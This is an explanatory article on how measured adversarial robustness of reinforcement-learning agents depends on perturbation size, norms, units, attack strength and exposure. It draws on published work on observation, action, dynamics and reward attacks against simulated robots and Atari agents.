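# How the measured robustness of trained agents depends on attack budget and perturbation size

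## What a robustness test of an agent measures

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error how to act in an environment, collecting a numerical reward. Training produces a policy, which is a rule, now nearly always a neural network, that maps what the agent observes to what it does. A policy's adversarial robustness is how well it keeps performing when someone deliberately corrupts its observations. Researchers usually report it as one number, the score under attack at a single perturbation size, which they write as epsilon. But the score changes with epsilon, how often the attacker acts, and how good the attack is. A degradation curve gives a fuller description by plotting performance under attack against epsilon, with every other attack setting fixed.

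In the Walker2d task, for example, an agent controls a simulated walking robot in the MuJoCo physics simulator. At each time step, the agent's policy receives 17 numbers, mostly joint angles and the speeds of the body's parts, and outputs torques for the joints. The simulator then computes the body's next position and gives a reward, mainly for moving forward and staying upright. An episode runs from the starting pose until the robot falls or time runs out. The return is the total reward over an episode, and the clean return is the return with no attack.

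In an observation attack, an attacker alters the sensor readings before they reach the policy. Epsilon is the most that the attacker may change them at any one step. For example, the robot's knee angle might be 0.40, in rescaled units, while the policy receives 0.43. The policy picks a torque suited to the false angle, the simulator applies that torque to the actual leg, and the robot ends the step in a slightly worse position than it otherwise would have. A few dozen of these small errors can be enough to make the robot fall if the attacker chooses them so that their effects compound.

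### The attack in symbols

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, gave this set-up its standard formal shape, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function $R$, transition probabilities $p$ for the next state, and a discount factor $\gamma$ that makes later rewards count for less. The adversarial version adds one ingredient: for each true state $s$, a set of states that the attacker may show to the policy in its place. In most experiments that set is a ball of radius epsilon,

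$$B_\epsilon(s) = \{x : \|x - s\|_\infty \le \epsilon\}.$$

The norm here is the largest change in any single coordinate, so all 17 of the robot's readings may move by up to epsilon at once. An attacker is a function $h$ that picks one member of the ball for each state. A time step then runs as follows:

1. The environment is in state $s_t$.
2. The attacker passes $h(s_t)$, some point in $B_\epsilon(s_t)$, to the policy.
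3. The policy $\pi$ draws an action $a_t$ from $\pi(\cdot \mid h(s_t))$.
4. The environment moves to $s_{t+1}$ with probability $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ and pays $R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$.

The last step always uses the true state, so the attacker can affect the world only through the action the policy takes. This test differs from another branch of robust reinforcement learning, in which the agent observes correctly but the physics changes (a heavier leg, a more slippery floor). The budget renews at every step, so an attacker who uses all of epsilon at step 10 has all of it again at step 11.

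A toy problem from Zhang and colleagues shows how much damage false observations can do on their own. It has three states and two actions, and in each state one action earns a reward of 1 and the other earns nothing. The best policy takes action 2 in state 1 and action 1 in the other two states. With a discount factor of 0.99, it is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The attacker can show the agent any state in place of the true one. If it shows state 2 when the agent is in state 1, and state 1 when the agent is in state 2 or 3, the policy picks the wrong action every time and earns 0. A policy that ignores its observations and picks each action with equal probability is worth 50 with or without the attack.

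Those two values, 0 and 50, are the floors of the two policies. A policy's floor is the return its curve falls to when the attacker can send it any observation. The floor depends on both the policy and the task, and a high floor can simply mean that the policy ignores its observations, as the coin-flipper does.

### The worst-case curve

Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, write $H_\epsilon$ for the set of all attackers that stay inside the ball at every state. The worst-case curve is the return that the policy gets against the best of them:

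$$J_{\mathrm{wc}}(\epsilon) = \min_{h \in H_\epsilon} \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\Big], \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h(s_t)).$$

Theoretical work usually discounts later rewards, while experiments mostly report the undiscounted total, but everything below applies to both. When epsilon is zero, the only attacker in the set leaves the agent's observations unchanged, so the curve starts at the clean return.

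The curve can never rise from there as $\epsilon$ grows. If $\epsilon_1 < \epsilon_2$, every point within $\epsilon_1$ of a state is also within $\epsilon_2$ of it, so every attacker in $H_{\epsilon_1}$ is also in $H_{\epsilon_2}$. The minimum over the larger set is therefore no higher than the minimum over the smaller one. The proof uses no facts about the network or the task, and it also holds for attackers with memory or randomness, as long as the same kind of attacker is available at both sizes. It does require the same policy, norm, units and exposure at both sizes, where exposure is the share of time steps in an episode that the attacker perturbs (100% in the set-up above). The proof doesn't determine the shape of the curve, which could fall gradually, drop sharply or stay flat.

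Zhang and colleagues supply a procedure that computes the worst case exactly for a problem with a handful of states. For each state, it finds the false observation that leads to the lowest expected value, and it repeats this until the values settle, which they prove must happen. The procedure does not work for a walking robot, which has a continuum of states. They also prove that finding the best attacker is itself a reinforcement-learning problem, in which the attacker's actions are false observations and its reward is the negative of the agent's reward. One can therefore train an attacker, but this training is no more guaranteed to find the optimum than training a robot to walk is.

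In practice, people run the attacks they have and record the returns. This gives an upper estimate of the worst-case curve, because a better attack may exist. The gap can be large. Zhang and colleagues trained a Walker2d policy with a common algorithm called PPO and no defence, then attacked it at an epsilon of 0.05. Its clean return, averaged over 50 episodes, was about 4,620. Random noise reduced that to 4,480, and two attacks that search deliberately for harmful observations reduced it to 4,589 and 4,469. With only these three attacks, the measured loss would have been about 3%. A fourth attack, Robust Sarsa, reduced the return to 914. It first learns its own estimate of how much each action is worth to the victim, then uses that estimate to choose perturbations.

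A pole-balancing policy in the same experiments is a starker example. At an epsilon of 0.3, four of the five attacks left its score at a perfect 1,000, and the fifth cut it to 92. Attacks can miss a policy's weakness this badly partly because many of them choose each step's perturbation in isolation. Sun and colleagues call such attackers myopic because they stop the agent from taking its best action now, whereas an attacker that planned ahead would steer it towards a bad state several steps later.

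Measured points are also averages over a limited number of episodes, so they can be too high or too low. In the same experiments, an undefended policy for a simulated humanoid scored about 5,271 without perturbation and 5,648 under random noise. The true worst-case return cannot exceed the clean return, because the attacker can always choose to change nothing. A measured return above the clean one means either that too few episodes were run or that the attack pushes the policy in harmless, possibly even helpful, directions.

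### The first demonstration, and the same design since

According to *RoAd-RL* (2026), a software library and benchmark for this kind of testing, the first systematic demonstration was *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017). Huang and colleagues trained agents to play four Atari games, Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. For each game and each of three learning algorithms, they trained five policies from different random initial weights and kept up to three of the best. Each policy received the last four screens, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1.

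For the attack they borrowed the fast gradient sign method from research on image classifiers. The attacker computes a single gradient, which gives for each pixel the direction that makes the policy's preferred action less likely, and then moves every pixel by epsilon in that direction:

$$\eta = \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x)\big),$$

where $x$ is the screen, $\eta$ is the perturbation and $L$ is a loss that grows as the policy moves away from its preferred action. In many cases an epsilon of 0.001 cut the return by half or more. That is about a quarter of one grey level in an ordinary 8-bit image, so rounding the picture to 8 bits would erase the change.

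Huang and colleagues tested several sizes of epsilon under three norms. One capped the change to each pixel, and the other two capped the perturbation's Euclidean length ($\ell_2$) and the sum of its absolute changes ($\ell_1$). They scaled the $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$ caps to match the largest total change the per-pixel cap allowed under each norm. With 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 inputs, an epsilon of 0.001 gives the $\ell_1$ attacker a total of about 28, enough to change about 28 inputs from black to white. For a given epsilon, the $\ell_1$ attacks did the most harm, in one Pong example by adding a fake ball below the real one. The same epsilon can therefore describe quite different attacks.

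The experiments also compared white-box and black-box attackers. A white-box attacker has the policy network and can compute gradients through it. A black-box attacker lacks that access, so Huang and colleagues had it train a substitute policy on the same game, compute perturbations against the substitute, and apply them to the target. The return fell less when the attacker knew less, but in most games even a substitute trained with a different learning algorithm produced perturbations that reduced the return significantly, especially at larger epsilon.

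The size of the returns and any ranking of the learning algorithms are provisional, for two reasons. Each result averages only ten episodes, and the work uses a one-step attack, chosen because it needs little compute even though it was expected to succeed less often than a more intensive one. The results are still enough to establish that the weakness exists, because even this weak attack halves the return.

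Papers from 2026 still use the basic design. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) perturbs every observation within a per-step ball on three MuJoCo locomotion tasks, with one customary epsilon per task, and reports the lowest return across three families of attack. *Beyond $L_\infty$-Norm Sets* (2026) uses the same three tasks with four attackers and likewise keeps the largest loss any of them achieves. Sweeps over epsilon exist but tend to be supplementary. For instance, *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) includes one among its additional results, with a single attack at three sizes.

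Researchers now put more effort into attacking the agents they test. Andam and colleagues ran 2,328 differently configured attackers for each training method on each task. By their count, earlier work used 30, 50 or 216. Running more attackers is a sensible way to tighten the upper estimate of robustness that a test gives, but the result is still an upper estimate.

### Reading a table of returns

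The figures below are invented. They describe one walking policy under two attacks, A and B, each perturbing every step.

| Epsilon | Return under attack A | Return under attack B | Lowest return found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| 0.05 | 3,700 | 3,800 | 3,700 |
| 0.10 | 1,900 | 2,600 | 1,900 |
| 0.15 | 2,300 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| 0.20 | 900 | 1,000 | 900 |

The last column is the lower envelope, the lowest return that any tested attack found at each epsilon. Leaving sampling error aside, the worst-case curve lies at or below this column in every row. The rise from 1,900 to 2,300 under attack A cannot be a rise in the policy's worst-case return, because the perturbations that produced 1,900 were still available at 0.15. Attack A performed poorly at that epsilon, and without attack B the table would have overstated the worst-case return there by at least 1,100.

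The critical epsilon is the smallest epsilon at which the return falls below a stated level. Here the level is 2,000, half the clean return, and the smallest tested epsilon at which the return falls below it is 0.10. The true critical epsilon is at most 0.10 and may well be lower. Attack B alone would have given 0.15, so a weak attack makes a policy appear to tolerate larger perturbations than it does.

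The area under the curve summarizes the whole range in one number. Joining the points of the last column with straight lines gives an area of 462.5, compared with 800 for a policy that lost nothing. The straight lines are a guess at the values between tested sizes. Monotonicity guarantees only that the worst case between two tested sizes is no higher than the value at the smaller size, so the area is at most 540. Other versions of the measure rescale the area so that different policies can be compared on the same scale.

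Such a table shows that the return drops by 1,800 between perturbation sizes of 0.05 and 0.10, but not whether it drops gradually or suddenly at 0.07. The 900 in the bottom row may not be the lowest possible return, since the next size up might reduce it to 200. The table also doesn't show how many episodes each entry is based on.

The return also may not reflect the kind of failure that matters most. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) tested controllers whose training penalised unsafe behaviour, and recorded a safety cost alongside the return. On MetaDrive, a driving simulator, the mean return was 256.5 without an attack and 254.7, 255.8 and 246.7 at three sizes of epsilon, while the mean cost per episode rose from 0.01 to 11.93. On a drone task, the cost per step rose from 0.092 to 0.264 as epsilon increased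 from 0.01 to 0.20, but the total cost per episode fell at the larger sizes because the share of episodes that ended early rose from 4% to 94%.

A return is the same kind of total, so the 900 in the bottom row could come from a robot that walks perfectly until it falls just under a quarter of the way through the episode, or from one that stays on its feet throughout but hardly moves.

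## What epsilon means in different units and for different targets

An epsilon of 0.05 can be an error too small to matter or one that ruins the policy, depending on the norm used to measure the change and the units of the observations. An attacker may instead perturb the policy's actions, the physics or the reward, and then the budget limits a different kind of quantity.

### Measuring the same change in different norms

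Suppose a policy should receive the four readings (0.40, −1.20, 0.00, 2.10) and an attacker replaces them with (0.43, −1.20, −0.04, 2.10). The perturbation is δ = (0.03, 0, −0.04, 0). Its size depends on the norm:

- The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any one reading, here 0.04.
- The $\ell_2$ norm is the Euclidean length, here √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05.
- The $\ell_0$ "norm" is the number of readings that changed, here 2.

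An $\ell_\infty$ budget suits an attacker who can make every sensor slightly wrong. An $\ell_2$ budget gives the attacker a fixed total to spread over many readings or concentrate on one. An $\ell_0$ budget suits an attacker who has taken complete control of a few sensors. It limits how many readings change but not how much each one changes. Doubling a perturbation therefore leaves its $\ell_0$ size the same, so $\ell_0$ is not strictly a norm.

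For an observation with $n$ readings, the first two are related by

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \;\le\; \|\delta\|_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{n}\,\|\delta\|_\infty .$$

Walker2d has 17 readings, so an $\ell_\infty$ epsilon of 0.05 permits an $\ell_2$ change of up to 0.05 × √17, about 0.21. The attacker reaches that maximum by changing every reading by the full 0.05. If the attacker changes only one reading, the two norms are equal.

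The $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 0.05 therefore contains the $\ell_2$ ball of radius 0.05 and fits inside the $\ell_2$ ball of radius 0.21. Enlarging the set of attacks cannot raise the worst-case return, so the worst-case return at an $\ell_\infty$ epsilon of 0.05 lies between those at $\ell_2$ budgets of 0.21 and 0.05. This bracket is very wide. In 17 dimensions, the outer ball has about 31,000 times the volume of the $\ell_\infty$ box, and the inner ball has about a millionth of the box's volume. An attacker with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.21 can also use all of it on the knee angle and move that reading four times as far as the $\ell_\infty$ attacker could.

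A little calculus shows what decides the exchange rate. Let $g$ be the gradient, with respect to the observation, of whatever the attacker wants to lower, such as an estimate of how good the policy's chosen action is. For small perturbations, the biggest drop the attacker can cause is $\epsilon\|g\|_1$ under an $\ell_\infty$ budget and $\epsilon\|g\|_2$ under an $\ell_2$ budget, where $\|g\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute entries of $g$. The two attackers do equal damage when

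$$\epsilon_2 = \epsilon_\infty \, \frac{\|g\|_1}{\|g\|_2}.$$

That ratio is 1 if the policy is sensitive to only one reading and √n if it is equally sensitive to all of them. The $\ell_2$ equivalent of 0.05 on Walker2d can therefore be anything from 0.05 to 0.21, and it can differ between two policies for the same robot or between two steps of one episode. Multiplying by √n gives the $\ell_2$ length of the largest perturbation the attacker can make, but that length is an equally harmful budget only if the policy is equally sensitive to all the readings.

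### Units, normalisation and clipping

A simulated robot's readings include angles, heights and speeds, which have no common scale, so Zhang and colleagues apply epsilon to normalised states. For agents trained with DDPG, an algorithm that learns a single action for each observation, they divide each reading by its standard deviation, computed from data that an undefended policy collected without attacks. An epsilon of 0.05 then corresponds to a raw change of 0.05 times that reading's standard deviation.

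Suppose a knee joint's angle has a standard deviation of 0.2 radians and its speed has a standard deviation of 3 radians per second. A normalised epsilon of 0.05 allows errors of up to 0.01 radians (about 0.6 degrees) in the angle and 0.15 radians per second in the speed. A raw epsilon of 0.05 allows five times as much error in the angle (0.05 radians) but only a third as much in the speed (0.05 radians per second). Because switching conventions changes the two limits by different factors, no single conversion factor can make the two attacks equivalent.

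The standard deviations also depend on which policy collected the data. A policy that runs fast produces a wider range of speeds than one that shuffles. If each policy uses its own standard deviations, the same epsilon allows larger perturbations in radians per second against the faster policy, which makes it look more fragile than it is. Taking the standard deviations from a single baseline policy, as Zhang and colleagues do for DDPG, avoids this problem.

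For images, a natural unit for epsilon is the step between neighbouring brightness levels in an 8-bit picture. With brightness scaled to run from 0 to 1, a step is 1/255, or about 0.004. Zhang and colleagues use an epsilon of 1/255 on Atari games, about four times the 0.001 with which Huang and colleagues halved returns. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a library and benchmark of robust training methods, uses 8/255 for a car-racing game. Code that leaves pixels on their original scale of 0 to 255 would record 1/255 and 8/255 as 1 and 8. An epsilon of 1 is therefore the smallest possible change to an 8-bit pixel on the 0-to-255 scale, but the full range from black to white on the 0-to-1 scale.

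The attacks of Zhang and colleagues clip the perturbed observation to the valid range for each input, so a black pixel can only become brighter and a white one only darker. In a game with a large black background, this leaves the attacker with fewer useful perturbations than epsilon alone would allow.

In their PPO experiments, Zhang and colleagues also clip normalised states to between −10 and 10, which is ten standard deviations either side of the mean. This range is far too wide to constrain an attacker whose epsilon is 0.05. For an $\ell_0$ attacker who fully controls a sensor, however, it is the only limit on the size of a perturbation, and it allows the reading to change by up to 20.

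The effect of a given epsilon also depends on whether the attacker acts before or after clipping. Suppose the software clips a reading of 14 standard deviations to 10, and epsilon is 0.05. An attacker at the sensor who changes 14 to 13.95 achieves nothing, because both values become 10. An attacker who alters the network's input directly can change 10 to 9.95.

### Where the customary values come from

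Most work on MuJoCo uses the same few values of epsilon. In September 2026 Andam and colleagues still tested at 0.15 on HalfCheetah (a two-legged runner), 0.075 on Hopper (a one-legged robot) and 0.05 on Walker2d. Chen and colleagues use the same three values for robust training.

The Hopper and Walker2d values come from the 2020 experiments of Zhang and colleagues, which did not include HalfCheetah. Zhang, Chen and colleagues added HalfCheetah in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) and used 0.15 for it and for Ant, a four-legged robot. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) lists the same four values, each beside the number of readings in the task.

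In the 2020 paper, Zhang and colleagues say the permitted perturbations should be "neighbouring" states specific to the task, such as bounded measurement errors, so that the observation stays meaningful though inaccurate. But they don't calculate epsilon from this principle, cite a sensor with an error of 0.075 standard deviations, or explain why Hopper's value should be 50% larger than Walker2d's. Andam and colleagues say they keep the standard budgets so that their results remain comparable with earlier ones. That is a good reason to report a result at 0.075, but it isn't evidence that a real robot would face errors of that size.

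The 2020 paper gives Hopper's epsilon as 0.05 in one table and 0.075 in the main results, but the returns under the Robust Sarsa attack are identical in both (779.4 for the undefended policy), so one label must be wrong. The 0.05 is probably the misprint, because the DDPG results and the later papers all give 0.075.

The DDPG agents in the same paper faced a much wider range of perturbation sizes. In the table below, the $\ell_2$ column is epsilon times the square root of the number of readings. The last three columns show the undefended agent's returns, averaged over 50 episodes.

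| Environment | Readings | Epsilon ($\ell_\infty$) | Largest $\ell_2$ change | No attack | Random noise | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 111 | 0.2 | 2.11 | 1,487 | 1,473 | 142 |
| Hopper | 11 | 0.075 | 0.25 | 3,302 | 3,086 | 606 |
| InvertedPendulum | 4 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 92 |
| Reacher | 11 | 1.5 | 4.97 | −4.4 | −8.7 | −27.9 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 1,870 | 1,828 | 790 |

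Reacher, in which a robot arm moves its tip to a target, has an epsilon of 1.5 standard deviations, 30 times Walker2d's 0.05. If a reading follows a bell curve, about 87% of its values lie within 1.5 standard deviations of the mean, and only about 4% lie within 0.05. The attacker on Reacher can therefore replace a typical reading with nearly any other typical reading, which is close to the unlimited attack that defines a policy's lowest score. Random noise of that size doubles the arm's penalty, whereas in the other four tasks random noise reduces the return by less than 7%.

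Zhang and colleagues seem to have chosen epsilon separately for each task so that the best attack would do serious damage without making the test hopeless, though they don't say so. If so, the customary epsilons already reflect each task's fragility, and a reader can't use them to tell which task is more fragile. The values are also less settled than their long use suggests, since Ant's was 0.2 in 2020 and 0.15 in 2021.

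### Why equal epsilons are not equally hard

Zhang and colleagues used an epsilon of 0.075 in their PPO experiments for both Hopper and Humanoid, a simulated person whose observations contain 376 readings. They trained a policy for each with the same defence, which penalises the policy according to how much its actions change when its observations are perturbed. Under the strongest of five attacks, the Hopper policy's return fell 60%, from 3,523 to 1,403, and the Humanoid policy's fell 8%, from 6,624 to 6,074.

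The number of readings can't explain this, because it would have the opposite effect. At an epsilon of 0.075, the attacker on Humanoid can make an $\ell_2$ change of up to 1.45, nearly six times the maximum on Hopper.

Andam and colleagues found a similar mismatch. They trained policies with eight methods on each of three tasks, and for seven of the eight, the Hopper policy lost a larger share of its return at an epsilon of 0.075 than the HalfCheetah policy lost at 0.15. With the plain smoothness penalty, tasks with smaller epsilons had larger losses, at 23% on HalfCheetah (0.15), 68% on Hopper (0.075) and 93% on Walker2d (0.05). Each figure comes from one selected agent, and returns vary a great deal between episodes, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. The direction of the difference between Hopper and HalfCheetah is harder to dismiss because it holds for seven methods.

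Part of the reason is that the tasks have different rules for ending an episode. A HalfCheetah episode continues to its time limit even if the robot ends up on its back, whereas a Hopper episode ends when the robot falls, which happens easily because it has only one leg. A run of bad torques may therefore set the HalfCheetah robot back by a second but end the Hopper episode.

The other part is the margin for error, which normalisation doesn't account for. Suppose a robot stays upright as long as the torso angle given to its policy is within 0.02 radians of the true value. If the angle normally varies with a standard deviation of 0.2 radians, the robot can tolerate a normalised error of 0.1. If the same robot moves more stiffly, so that the standard deviation is 0.05, it can tolerate 0.4. Dividing by the standard deviation scales each reading by how much it usually varies, which may not match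 how accurate the task requires it to be.

Adding readings can help the attacker or the policy. It gives the attacker more places to put errors, but it may also give the policy several ways to work out the same fact, so that the policy relies less on any one reading. Readings that the policy ignores increase the √n in the conversion formula without helping the attacker.

### Budgets for actions, dynamics and rewards

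An attacker who controls the link between the policy and the motors can alter the action after the policy has chosen it. The simplest budget is again a ball, now around the action. The attacker adds an error of at most epsilon to each torque and clips the result to what the motor can deliver. Zhang and colleagues point out that such an attacker could use the critic from their Robust Sarsa attack to search the ball for the action with the lowest estimated value. The attacker could learn that critic by watching the agent and its environment, without seeing inside the policy network.

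Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, define the budget in two other ways. Both use a number α between 0 and 1. Let $b$ be the agent's action and $\bar b$ the adversary's. In the noisy version the environment receives a blend of the two,

$$a = (1-\alpha)\,b + \alpha\,\bar b,$$

and in the probabilistic version it receives $\bar b$ with probability α and $b$ otherwise.

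With torques between −1 and 1, an α of 0.1 in the noisy version lets the adversary turn a torque of 1 into 0.8, but it can move a torque of 0 only as far as 0.1 or −0.1. The size of the attack therefore depends on the torque the policy chose, and a policy that pushes its motors to the limit is exposed to larger changes than one that uses small torques. The largest possible change is 2α, so an α of 0.1 is not the same as an additive epsilon of 0.1.

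In the probabilistic version, α is the expected share of time steps on which the adversary fully replaces the agent's action, so it measures exposure rather than size. With an α of 0.1, the adversary replaces about 100 actions over 1,000 steps. For the same $b$ and $\bar b$, the two versions produce the same action on average, but a robot can often correct a 10% error at every step and may not recover from one full push in the wrong direction.

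An attacker who perturbs observations can cause only the actions that the policy would take for some observation within epsilon of the true one. The same observation epsilon therefore leads to small action errors in a smooth policy and large ones in a policy whose actions change sharply between nearby observations. An action epsilon gives the attacker the same additive range against both policies, apart from clipping. Comparing the two epsilons on one axis would require a common scale, such as how much each attack reduces the return.

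When the target is the physics of the environment, the budget is a set of possible worlds. Chen and colleagues write the aim of robust training in this setting as

$$\max_\pi \; \inf_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \; J(\pi; P, r_0),$$

where $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of transition rules that the environment might follow, $r_0$ is the ordinary reward and $J$ is the expected return. In practice $\mathcal{P}$ is often a range of physical parameters, for instance every leg mass within 20% of the normal one and every friction coefficient within 30%. Such a budget needs to specify whether the mass stays fixed for a whole episode or can change at every step. An adversary who can change it during the episode is at least as strong, since leaving it fixed is one of the options.

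A degradation curve for these tests has to plot the lowest return found anywhere in the permitted range of masses against the width of that range. Suppose a policy earns 3,700 with a leg 10% lighter than normal, 4,000 with its normal leg and 3,200 with a leg 10% heavier. The curve's value at 10% is then 3,200. The curve can't rise, because a wider range includes every mass in a narrower one. Plotting return against the mass itself can mislead, because the return then rises and falls even when there is no error in the test.

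Some adversaries act on the physics directly. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto and colleagues, 2017), a second agent acts on the environment while the first one learns, to make the first robust to changes in mass, length or friction. If the second agent pushes on the robot's body, its budget is a force. In *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Xiao and colleagues (2022) consider attackers who might change the environment's dynamics as well as the observations. They also design perturbations that can be printed and placed in the physical world, and test them on a real robot. A budget for a printed pattern has to cover its area and position as well as its colours.

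Reward corruption differs from attacks on other targets because a trained policy normally does not see its reward. If someone falsifies the rewards after training, the agent's score changes but its behavior does not. Zhang and colleagues therefore class reward manipulation as an attack on training, similar to poisoning a data set. The budget can limit the change to any one reward, the share of rewards the attacker alters, or the total change over training.

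Each point on a reward-corruption curve requires training a new policy on the corrupted rewards, so the curve describes a training method, whereas an observation-attack curve describes one fixed policy. The reward scale also matters, because multiplying all rewards by ten leaves the best policy unchanged but makes a corruption of 0.5 one-tenth as large relative to the rewards. Many training programs also clip rewards. The 2020 experiments clipped them to between −1 and 1 on Atari, where a falsified reward of 1,000 would do no more harm than a falsified reward of 1.

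A policy's robustness curve for one target poorly predicts its curve for another. Chen and colleagues tested 273 configurations that shifted observations, actions, dynamics or rewards, delayed control signals, or changed the meaning of what the agent saw. Robust training methods did better than standard ones on average, but both groups got markedly worse as the shifts grew. The kind of shift a method was designed for did not reliably predict where it would do well.

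### Changes that a norm describes badly

The norms above compare two images pixel by pixel, so they can rank changes in an order that doesn't match their importance to the task. Suppose a Pong screen of 84 by 84 pixels shows a white ball, two pixels wide and two high, on a black background. If an attacker moves the ball to the other side of the court, four pixels turn black and four turn white. This change has an $\ell_\infty$ size of 1, the maximum, and an $\ell_2$ size of √8, about 2.8. If the attacker instead adds noise of 15/255 to every pixel, the $\ell_\infty$ size is about 0.06 and the $\ell_2$ size is about 4.9. Moving the ball is therefore 17 times larger than the noise by the $\ell_\infty$ norm, but smaller by the $\ell_2$ norm, even though the noise leaves the ball where it was. Shifting the whole picture sideways by one pixel would also have an $\ell_\infty$ size of 1, though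 a human player would hardly notice.

Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, tested policies against natural changes of this kind, including rotating and shifting the image, which require no access to the policy network. The changes lowered the agents' performance, and policies with ordinary training were more robust to them than policies trained to withstand norm-bounded attacks. Those defences were built for a small ball around each image, and a rotation is far outside it. Rotating an 84-pixel image by three degrees moves the content at its edge by about two pixels, enough to change a pixel on a sharp boundary from black to white.

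A rotation changes the whole image but not what it shows. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, set out to change an image's content. They argue that recent defences seem strong because norm-bounded attacks are weak on images. In a driving-simulator scene, an attack that followed the policy's gradients with an epsilon of 15/255 covered the image in visible noise but left every pedestrian in place. The researchers also object to rotations and shifts, arguing that people can spot them or existing defences can undo them.

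Their attack, SHIFT, uses a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise in many small steps. It works as follows:

1. The attacker records ordinary episodes and trains the diffusion model to generate a plausible next frame from the frames before it.
2. The attacker trains a second network, an autoencoder, to recognise frames that the environment would not produce.
3. During the attack, the diffusion model generates a false frame. The attacker steers it towards frames that lead the policy to an action with a low estimated value in the true situation, and uses the autoencoder to keep them realistic.

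One variant, SHIFT-O, follows the true history but changes a detail, such as by deleting a pedestrian from a crossing. The other, SHIFT-I, shows the agent a consistent but imaginary trajectory in which the car has already passed the crossing. In both cases the car drives on when it should brake.

Sun and colleagues report that SHIFT breaks all known defences and lowers the return by more than 50% in various environments. Some of these defences also use diffusion models, to clean up the observation before the policy acts, and had held up against norm-bounded attacks with a large epsilon.

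This is consistent with the earlier results for those defences, which concerned perturbations inside a ball, but it shows that a flat curve out to 15/255 may reveal little about robustness to an attacker who is free to redraw the scene. The attacker in these experiments was also very well equipped, with access to the policy, all its defences, a clean copy of the environment and the true state at every moment.

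Some of the lost return may be impossible for any defence to recover. If the agent's only camera shows an empty crossing, and the previous frames are consistent with that, even a perfect driver has no reason to brake. SHIFT-I is close to an attack that can send the policy any observation. In the three-state toy problem, that unrestricted attack reduced the best policy's return from 100 to 0. A drop of more than 50% therefore combines the policy's mistakes with the effect of missing information, and we can't separate the two from the size of the drop alone.

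SHIFT still limits its perturbations, but those limits are hard to use as the horizontal axis of a curve. Sun and colleagues define a frame as realistic if its $\ell_2$ distance to the nearest frame the environment could produce is below a threshold. Nobody can compute that distance for a complicated simulator, so they use the autoencoder's reconstruction error instead. They also limit the distance between the true and false frames, summed over the last several steps, and substitute standard image-similarity scores for it. One could plot the return against either substitute, but a realism threshold of 0.1 under one laboratory's autoencoder has no fixed relation to 0.1 under another's.

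## How often, when and how many times the attacker acts

Epsilon limits the size of each perturbation, not how many there are or when they occur. Two laboratories can therefore use the same norm, the same units and an epsilon of 0.05 and still run very different attacks. For example, one might perturb all 1,000 steps of a walking robot's episode, while the other perturbs only ten, each as the robot shifts its weight from one leg to the other.

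Exposure therefore works as a second budget. As with epsilon, increasing it can't raise the worst-case return, because the attacker can always leave the extra steps alone. The worst-case return depends on both epsilon and exposure, but a degradation curve varies only epsilon and holds exposure fixed, usually at 100%. So one policy can have a higher worst-case return than another at 100% exposure and a lower one at 10%.

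### Choosing which steps to attack

Huang and colleagues perturbed every screen in their 2017 experiments. Lin, Hong and colleagues objected in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) that this makes the attacker easier to detect and that most of the perturbations achieve nothing. In Pong, a wrong move does no harm while the ball is on the far side of the court, but it can lose the agent a point when the ball is about to reach the paddle.

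They wrote the attacker's problem with a switch $b_t$ for each step, which is 1 if the attacker perturbs that step and 0 otherwise:

$$\min_{b,\,\delta} \; R(\bar s_1, \dots, \bar s_L) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \bar s_t = s_t + b_t \delta_t, \quad \sum_t b_t \le \Gamma .$$

Here $R$ is the expected return, $\delta_t$ is the perturbation at step $t$, and $\Gamma$ is the largest number of steps the attacker may perturb. An episode of $L$ steps has $2^L$ possible choices of which steps to perturb, or about $10^{301}$ for 1,000 steps. Each perturbation also changes what the agent sees later, so the attacker can't decide on each step separately.

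Lin and colleagues replaced this search with a rule of thumb. At each step the attacker computes the gap between the probabilities of the policy's most and least preferred actions,

$$c(s_t) = \max_a \pi(a \mid s_t) - \min_a \pi(a \mid s_t),$$

and attacks only if the gap is at least a threshold β. When the ball is near the paddle, a Pong policy might give "up" a probability of 0.90 and "down" 0.02, a gap of 0.88. With the ball far away the probabilities might be 0.35 and 0.30, a gap of 0.05. With β at 0.5, the attacker strikes in the first case and waits in the second. When it strikes, it searches for a small perturbation that makes the policy choose its least preferred action. The search stopped once the largest pixel change was below 0.007, a little under two grey levels in an 8-bit image.

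The experiments used agents trained with either A3C or DQN on five Atari games. Lin and colleagues varied β to measure how the return changed with the share of steps attacked. On average, attacking 25% of the steps lowered the return as much as attacking all of them.

That figure has two possible explanations. The rule may pick the steps that matter, or the full attack may already have reduced the return to its minimum, so that extra perturbations could not lower it further. Attacking a random quarter of the steps would help to distinguish between these explanations, but Lin and colleagues compared their rule only with attacking every step.

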